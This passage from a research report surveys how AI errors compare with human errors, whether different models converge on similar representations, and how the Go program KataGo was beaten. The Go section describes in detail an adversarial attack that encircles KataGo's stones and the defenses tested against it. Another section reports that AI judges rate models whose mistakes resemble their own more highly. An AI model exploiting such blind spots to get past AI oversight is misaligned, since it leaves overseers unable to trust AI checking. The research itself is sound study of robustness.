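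| Model's accuracy (person at 80%) | Agreement by chance | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 77% | 85% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 81% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A model that approaches a perfect score will therefore have a κ close to zero, however human its last few mistakes are.

For very accurate models, people's accuracy on the items the model misses is a more informative measure. In the example with two 80% observers, the person recognizes 60% of the pictures the model missed and 85% of the rest. This comparison still works when the model is 99% accurate, but collecting enough errors requires a very large test.

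Small tests also make κ imprecise. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that, even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, which is roughly the difference between people and machines in an influential earlier study. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

### Six years of tests on vision

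In the 2020 experiment, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "chair" or "dog". Sixteen image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while a person paired with ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a κ of 0.068. For a person paired with AlexNet, which dates from 2012, κ was 0.080, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the errors more human-like. On black silhouettes, however, more accurate networks did make more human-like errors.

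A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a much larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and pictures with added noise, and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets. Their errors still differed substantially from people's, but in many cases networks trained on more pictures, up to about a billion, made more human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues were cautiously optimistic that the difference was narrowing. When Klein and colleagues reanalyzed the data, people still agreed more with each other than with any network, but many differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise.

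Linsley, Feng and Serre were less optimistic in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). They compared networks with the brains of monkeys, whose vision resembles ours. For each network, they fitted a formula that used its internal activity for a set of pictures to predict how neurons in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, respond to the same pictures. They then tested the formula on other pictures.

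Among the networks that best predicted the neurons' responses, predictions improved with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point, the networks accounted for about half the variation in those responses. Above 70%, more accurate networks made worse predictions. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, predicted the responses no better than a network from 2019.

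In February 2026, Wolff, Klein and colleagues found that slightly blurring pictures before a network processed them made its errors more human-like. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* used the 17 sets of altered pictures to test a large network that had learned from captioned pictures. Without the blur, the network classified 78% of the pictures correctly, compared with 72% for people, and its κ with people was 0.28. Blurring raised κ to 0.37 without any further training, and lowered accuracy to 72%. The average κ between two people was 0.43, so blurring closed more than half of the gap.

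The likely reason is that the human eye and early visual processing filter out much of the fine detail in a picture shown for only a fifth of a second. The blur that worked best closely matched measurements of this filtering. The network therefore had more information than people did, and this unequal test produced some of its apparently alien behavior.

Wolff and colleagues also calculated the highest κ that any set of answers could achieve on this benchmark at each level of accuracy. This limit peaked at 0.674, at 67% accuracy, and fell toward zero as accuracy approached 100%. The peak is higher than the human figure of 0.43 because a model that gives the majority answer for each picture can agree with people more than they agree with each other.

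The most recent study, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026), tested 45 models, including those behind well-known chatbots, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already classified for earlier research. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, who averaged 71.9%. Only four of these also reached the average κ between two people, which was 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The median κ for the other 30 was 78% of the human average.

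Mistakes did not become steadily more human-like in newer versions. For Claude Opus, κ rose from 0.431 in version 4.5 to 0.589 in 4.6, fell to 0.329 in 4.7, and rose to 0.389 in 4.8. For Google's Gemini Pro, it rose from 0.372 in version 2.5 to 0.478 in 3.1. Much of this variation may be noise. Opus 4.6 got only 18 silhouettes wrong, so its κ would have been noticeably different if it had missed a few different ones.

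The study's title also overstates the findings, because more accurate models tended to have a slightly higher κ (rank correlation 0.38). Accuracy is a poor predictor of how human-like a model's errors are, but these results don't show that greater accuracy makes errors less human-like.

### What accuracy explains and what it doesn't

The ceiling on κ matters little in these studies. In Wolff and colleagues' study, people were 72% accurate and the unblurred network was 78% accurate, so its κ with any one person could have been as high as 0.84, but it was only 0.28. These averages hide some variation between sets of pictures, but matching people's accuracy can't be the main reason that blurring helped. In the silhouette test, GPT-5.4 Pro was the most accurate of all 45 models, at 85.1%, and its κ still matched the human figure. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 were equally accurate, at 78.7%,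 but had κ values of 0.482 and 0.389. Once models make almost no errors on a test, the ceiling will prevent κ from helping to settle the dispute.

Differences in which parts of an image the models rely on explain more. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used a game called ClickMe, in which people marked the parts of a photograph that mattered most for recognizing the object in it, while a network tried to name the object from those parts. For each of 84 other networks, the researchers calculated how strongly each pixel affected the answer and compared the resulting map with the human one. People mostly marked animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

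The most human-like network had 38% of the similarity that groups of people had with each other, while the most accurate had 22%. Only half of the networks did better than the average of all the human maps, a single fixed map that mostly highlights the middle of the picture. Linsley and colleagues found the same decline in a larger and newer collection of networks, some of which used watermarks and backgrounds as clues. The ceiling on κ can't explain this decline, because the similarity measure doesn't depend on counting errors.

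More training data made errors more human-like in 2021, while more accurate networks relied on less human-like features. These findings can both be true because a picture that is mostly noise is hard for anyone, so a network may fail on the same pictures as people even if it uses different clues. Geirhos and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that shared errors don't prove a shared strategy.

κ also ignores what the wrong answer was. If a person takes a bear for a dog and a model takes it for a truck, that counts as agreement. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer. They sorted the altered pictures by how hard people found them. On moderately hard ones, several models shared people's wrong answers nearly as often as other people did. Models that had learned from both pictures and language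 were the most consistently human-like, though overall no model came close to the agreement between people. The study didn't include the newer models that did so well on silhouettes.

### Training models to look where people look

If models make strange mistakes because they rely on unusual features, developers could train them to rely on more human ones. Fel and colleagues developed a method for this, the neural harmonizer. Ordinary training penalizes a network for naming the wrong object. The harmonizer also penalizes it when its map of important pixels differs, at several levels of detail, from the ClickMe map for the same photograph. The ClickMe maps used in training came from a collection of nearly 200,000.

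The four networks that Fel and colleagues trained this way were more human-like and more accurate than the same designs with ordinary training. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't have to make networks less human-like, at least at the level of accuracy these networks had reached.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether harmonized networks also resembled the brain more closely. Among 135 networks trained in other ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were worse at predicting the responses of neurons in two monkeys. Newer designs didn't help, and neither did more data from the internet or training to resist deliberately misleading images. Six harmonized networks predicted the responses significantly better than the best of the 135. These six used existing designs, so Linsley and colleagues concluded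 that training and data mattered far more than any difference in structure between the networks and the brain.

This is evidence against the idea that AI must keep making strange mistakes because it is built differently from human minds. But it also supports the view that jaggedness will last, because the improvement required a large collection of human judgments that ordinary training doesn't include. The experiments used networks that only classify pictures, and collecting human judgments about what matters in a legal argument or a business plan is much harder. Companies have little reason to try unless accuracy improves too, since few customers would accept the six-percentage-point drop in accuracy that blurring caused in exchange for more human-like mistakes.

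### Whether people and language models find the same questions hard

Research on language has produced more mixed results, partly because the tasks and measures vary. The closest match between models' and people's mistakes is in everyday reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested both on 160 problems that required inferring a likely explanation. People solved 82.5% of the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right but only 47.8% of those it got wrong, which was worse than guessing. Across all the models in the study, the share of models that solved a problem had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did.

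*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that both people and models could be accurate on one version of a problem about everyday causes and effects, yet fail on another that differed by one word and seemed to require the same knowledge. Sudden failures after a small change in wording are a standard example of jaggedness in AI, but people had them too. The models' answers often resembled a person's as closely as two people's answers resembled each other.

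Agreement was much lower when tasks involved searching documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with AI agents of similar overall accuracy and found agreement (κ) between 0.06 and 0.24. In one comparison, 64% of the failures specific to people were comprehension errors, while those specific to the model were evenly split between misunderstanding a document and not finding the right one. People also got tired and overlooked words such as "not" in questions that most models answered reliably.

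A correlation of 0.67 and a κ of 0.24 are closer than they look. The correlation compares averages over many people and models, which removes individual quirks, whereas κ compares one observer with another. Going by the figures for DeepSeek-R1, the model solved about 89% of the reasoning problems and had a κ of roughly 0.24 with a typical person, the same as the top of the range for the document agents.

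Exams are a useful test because thousands of students have already shown which questions are hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave questions from four exams to 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. They estimated how hard each question was for the models as a group and correlated this with its difficulty for students. A correlation of 1 would mean that models and students ranked the questions identically by difficulty.

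| Exam | Correlation between model and student difficulty | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

All four correlations are low, but the last column is more relevant to jaggedness. Most models correctly answered almost all the questions that students found easy. Models and students ranked the questions differently mainly because models found many hard questions easy, especially in medicine, where training on so much text helps. A low correlation can therefore come entirely from unexpected strengths, which are much less troublesome than unexpected weaknesses.

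Models also get easy questions wrong elsewhere. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", but that GPT-4o often got wrong by answering "torch". *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that models grading schoolwork were not reliably worse on the questions where human graders disagreed.

Most of these studies describe a single moment, so they can't establish a trend. *The Shared Word* (2026), a November study of 200 Dutch word puzzles, suggests how the pattern may change as models improve. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that were solved in all three human attempts and 17.8% of those solved in none. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of that hardest group. The researchers found no single feature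 of these puzzles that explained its success. The model seemed to be better at coming up with candidate answers and choosing among them.

### What human-like mistakes would show about jaggedness

The jaggedness index J compares whole tasks, while κ compares items within a task, so a model with a perfectly even capability profile could still make mistakes unlike people's. If a model matched the average person's score on every task but made its errors on random items, both J and κ would be 0. Another model might fail on the same silhouettes as people and still be very bad at reading clocks.

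A model that makes human-like choices in one task may not make them in another, even when the tasks are closely related. Athreya and Malladi also tested their 45 models on picking the odd color out of three, picking the odd object out of three, and counting the colors in a chart. The models' rankings on these tasks and the silhouette task agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62.

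The most direct evidence of a gap is items that people find easy and the model fails. The exams contained almost none. Guo and colleagues' photographs set contained a great many, because they kept only questions on which people agreed. Neither result represents everything people do with AI. To find out whether gaps are closing, researchers would have to choose items without regard to who finds them easy, then track the share that people get right and successive models get wrong.

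If models made more human-like mistakes, failing where people expect to fail, users such as the consultants who trusted GPT-4's wrong answer would know when to be careful. But they would also find the errors harder to catch, because they would tend to make the same ones. In the example with two observers who are each right 80% of the time, a person who checked the model's work by answering independently would also miss 4 of the 20 questions the model got wrong if their mistakes were unrelated. The person would miss 8 of them with a κ of 0.25, and all 20 with a κ of 1.

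## Whether different models come to represent the world alike

Models would probably make more human-like mistakes if they organized their knowledge of the world the way people do. Some researchers think all sufficiently capable models are converging on the same internal representation of the world, however they are trained. If so, differences in origin should matter less as models improve.

### Comparing two representations

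When a neural network processes a picture or a sentence, each of its layers turns the input into a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of the input. To compare two networks, researchers check whether inputs that get similar lists in one network also get similar lists in the other. They can't compare the two networks' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length, and the third number in one has no particular connection with the third number in the other.

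Suppose a vision model processes five pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each captioned picture, we find the two others that each model places closest to it.

| Item | Closest by picture (nearest first) | Closest by caption (nearest first) | Neighbors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | forest, dog | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 1 |
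| Forest | wolf, cat | wolf, dog | 1 |
| Sofa | cat, wolf | cat, dog | 1 |

The models have six neighbors in common out of a possible ten, so their score is 0.6. This measure is called mutual nearest neighbors. For n items and k neighbors each, it is

score = (1/n) × Σ (neighbors in common for item i) / k

A score of 0.6 is only slightly above chance here. Each item has four possible neighbors, so two models that chose neighbors at random would share half of them on average. In general, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

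### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either should recover a representation of that world.

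Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more alike than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that vision models represented as similar. The scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

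They suggest three causes. Each task rules out some ways of organizing information, so a model that does many tasks has fewer left. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Finally, neural networks tend toward simple solutions, which should keep large models from settling on needlessly complicated representations of their own.

They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealized world. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that don't. In the best such network, the similarity of a and b equals, up to a constant,

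log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the formula gives log 50. It gives the same answer for photographs as for written descriptions, as long as each thing has exactly one picture and one description. Real pictures and sentences don't match up so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

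The hypothesis supports the view that jaggedness is a passing phase. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on text will organize the visual world much as a model trained on photographs does, and gaps caused by narrow training data should shrink. Huh and colleagues also expect false statements to become rarer with scale, provided the data are varied enough. But they limit the claim to systems that do many tasks, because a specialized system may do better with shortcuts. They also point out that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

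### How much of the similarity is chance

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several common measures give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common.

One such measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items instead of only close neighbors. Unrelated networks get a positive CKA score by chance, and this score grows as the lists of numbers get longer relative to the number of items. Larger models usually have longer lists. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so a high score by chance is more likely.

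To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture was paired with a random one. They found the best match again for each of many shuffles, and set a threshold τ at about the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. A raw score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

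Gröger and colleagues applied this test to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85, because that measure's chance score depends on the number of neighbors and items compared, not on model size. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbors, but not in the overall arrangement or even in how far apart the neighbors are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

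The agreement about neighbors may also be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more items. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbors, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a car may simply be another car. In a collection of millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and these choices don't match even though both are sensible. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement held steady as the collection grew.

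They also reported that recent language models no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found in November that newer language models still became more similar to vision models as they improved, provided the captions were informative enough. But vision and language models remained much less similar to each other than models that process the same kind of data are.

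### Neighbors, trees and distances

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues disputed the conclusion that only local relationships converge (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*). CKA covers the whole collection, but it also depends on exact distances, which mutual nearest neighbors ignores. Either difference could explain why the two measures disagree.

You and colleagues therefore needed a measure that covered the whole collection but ignored distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n items with the smallest total length, and calculated the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For the five items in the table, both trees run sofa–cat–dog–wolf–forest, so the models would get a perfect score on this measure, although they scored only 0.6 for neighbors.

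The trees overlapped more than expected by chance for each of the same 204 pairs of models, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then gave less credit to links whose lengths differed between the models. When a 10% difference reduced a link's credit by about 60%, the average tree score fell to 35% of its original value and the average neighbor score to 39%. Stricter scoring necessarily lowers scores, but it also weakened the advantage of larger models. The researchers concluded that models converge on which things are related, both locally and across the whole collection, but much less on distances.

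A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the tree measure is less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of those the models' trees shared. The tree scores therefore mostly repeated the neighbor scores. The trees also shared more of the other links than would be expected by chance, but this overlap did not clearly grow with model size.

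Shi and colleagues also questioned the shuffling correction. In one family of language models, it changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, apparently because of how it handles the best match over layers. When they compared layers at a fixed depth, the correction didn't reverse the trend. They consider global convergence an open question, and think the fall that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to using a larger collection, which makes the comparison finer.

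All four analyses are compatible with the modest claim that vision and language models group things more similarly to each other as they improve. This supports the transient view only slightly, because many known gaps involve finer details. A vision model can group a photograph of a clock with other clocks without representing the time it shows.

### Mistakes that models share

People who use a model see its answers rather than its representations. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models' mistakes also become more alike as the models improve. Error consistency, the measure used to compare models with people, wasn't ideal because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues developed a version called CAPA, which uses the probability each model gives to every option in a multiple-choice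 question.

If the models drew their answers at random from these probabilities, they would give the same answer on some share of the questions, c_obs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that they give to the right answer. For questions with m options, unrelated models would agree on

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

and CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp). Two models that each give the right answer a probability of 0.5 on ten-option questions would agree 28% of the time by chance. If they actually agreed 50% of the time, their CAPA would be 0.31.

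Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two broad sets of difficult questions, the similarity of the models' mistakes, measured by CAPA, rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explained little of the trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. An AI checking another AI may therefore approve the errors it would make itself.

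*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on a four-option test, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a test with mostly ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies.

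Random choice is too easy a standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a four-option test, and two models make unrelated errors. If each model knows 60% of the true answers, they will give the same answer to about 36% of the questions on which both are marked wrong. If each knows 90%, they will do so about 73% of the time, because most of those questions are ones that both answered correctly. This effect is small for models that get about half the questions right, as Llama-3.1-70B did in the tests by Goel and colleagues, so it probably doesn't explain their result.

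Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter standard. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each, and allowed for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Pairs still averaged roughly 0.14 for shared failures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They also compared patterns in the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions by compressing the answers, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared failures, and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. Tieman and Markou don't claim to know which internal processes produce these patterns, but their method offers a way to choose models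 that are less likely to fail together.

Models' forecasting errors also appear closely related. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, though this figure is hard to interpret. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

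But two forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes, which by itself creates a correlation. If half the events happen and two forecasters pick unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not establish that the models share blind spots. A clearer sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

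Combining models helps less when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, averaging 30 models is about as useful as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

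Some pairs of strong models make largely different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. Eight of the models had very similar patterns of error, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the two best, Claude and Gemini, was 0.12. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the opposite when models judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for a leading model paired with a freely downloadable one. The overlap evidently depends on the task and on which models researchers compare.

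When different companies' models fail at the same tasks, switching to a competitor's model won't help. Shared failures suggest a shared cause, such as similar training text or methods. These failures aren't necessarily permanent, since a change in the shared methods could fix them in all the models at once.

### Like each other or like people

Models can become more like each other without becoming more like people. Suppose two models fail on the same ten questions that every adult finds easy. Their errors match perfectly but have nothing in common with human errors. The leading models learn from much of the same web text and practice many of the same checkable tasks, so they could well end up with similar strengths and weaknesses that differ from ours. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, on creative tasks, different models' answers resemble each other much more than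 different people's answers do.

Models may also share errors because they all learned them from people. Spiro compared how much models and human forecasters overestimated or underestimated the chance of events in five subject areas. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 for questions settled before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for later ones. Neither figure is reliable, because there were only five subject areas and only 60 questions in the later period.

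Research on color gives more support to the view that jaggedness is transient. Huh and colleagues describe work in which language models trained only on text represented colors in a way that closely matched how similar or different the colors look to people. The match was closer in larger models. But people describe colors often and fairly consistently, so text may be a much better source of information about color than about whether a sofa will fit through a door.

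Most direct comparisons with the brain use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. For example, a person in the scanner listens to a story, and a language model processes the same words. As in the studies of monkeys' vision, researchers fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal numbers. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's brain score.

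*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that they generally support convergence between models and brains. Several found higher brain scores for larger models. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size raised them by about the same amount. Models trained on several kinds of data also tended to score higher, although in one study the advantage appeared in language and social regions of the brain but not in visual ones.

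Other results in the review make the trend with size less convincing. Larger models give the formula longer lists of numbers to use, which can itself raise the score. When Lin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues found much the same problem with CKA. Training models to follow instructions raised brain scores by an average of 6% in one study, but another found no significant benefit once it compared models of the same size.

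Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to encounter, already had nearly the highest brain scores. Training on billions of words made models better at predicting text but hardly any more like the brain. Similarly, in the research on monkeys, the most accurate networks were not the best at predicting neurons' responses. Models may therefore come to resemble the brain early on, while they learn the basic structure of language or images, and then improve in ways that have little to do with the brain.

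A high brain score also doesn't mean that a model uses information as people do. The fitted formula uses whatever in the model's numbers helps to predict the scan. The model itself may not use that information when it answers, just as the small Llama and Qwen models didn't use the correct count of a repeated word.

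## Weaknesses that people can exploit in superhuman game-playing systems

If skill alone removed every weakness, the best programs for the board game Go should have none. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Each game has a clear winner, and an opponent can affect a program only by making legal moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a Go program shouldn't have to give up ordinary strength to become harder to trick, because a perfect player would be both strong and hard to trick.

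The programs are also far better than people. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the open-source program KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but he started with a two-stone handicap, worth 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

### How KataGo chooses its moves

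KataGo learned by playing against itself, with a method modeled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimated chance of winning. The program then searches. It follows a promising line of moves and replies, runs the network on the position at the end, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is a visit. AlphaZero-style programs explore whichever move has the highest value of

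Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to that move, and c sets how much the program explores. With c = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.1% gets a bonus of only 0.1 after 10,000 visits and 1 after a million. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but it may take a very long time to reach a good move that the network rates as unlikely.

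### An opponent that wins without playing well

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. They trained it much as KataGo had been trained, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching, it also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so they started it against an early, weak version. As it improved, they moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

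The first successful adversary that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game too early by passing. They blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary, which found a much deeper weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

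The new adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97% when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. The adversary won 82% of games against a million visits and 72% against ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. More search helps, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, which is far too slow for a practical defense.

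Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, so it is not a strong player in any ordinary sense. They can escape its trap by capturing the small group inside the ring before they lose the ring itself, which Tseng and colleagues say amateurs can do virtually every time.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, a large enough advantage for a human professional to beat any human or machine.

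Other players have used encircling attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, so KataGo isn't the only program with this weakness. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People could evidently adapt the attack to new opponents better than the adversary that found it.

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing dumb, even when the program starts with nine extra stones (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark suggests that the weakness was still there, though it wasn't a test.

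### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which an encircling attack was under way. Within months, the resulting networks almost always beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against one of these networks until it began winning again. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with newer networks and tested two more defenses.

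One defense was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version usually beat all the earlier adversaries.

For the other defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind language models. Each filter in a convolutional network covers only a small patch of the board, so information about a large ring has to pass through many layers. A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly. They estimated that theirs played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits.

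The table gives the results for adversaries trained against each program.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defense | Encircling | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, constructed positions | Encircling | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, constructed positions | Encircling | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, constructed positions | Encircling | 65,536 | 27% |
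| KataGo, December 2023, constructed positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, constructed positions | Encircling | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, constructed positions | Encircling | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repeated training | Encircling | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repeated training | Encircling | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Encircling | 65,536 | 78% |

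In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Repeated training gave some protection. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the version from before the nine rounds of training beat the final one in 66% of games.

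The later adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it. These differences seem slight to people and don't make the attack any harder for them to stop. KataGo learned to handle each variation without learning the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

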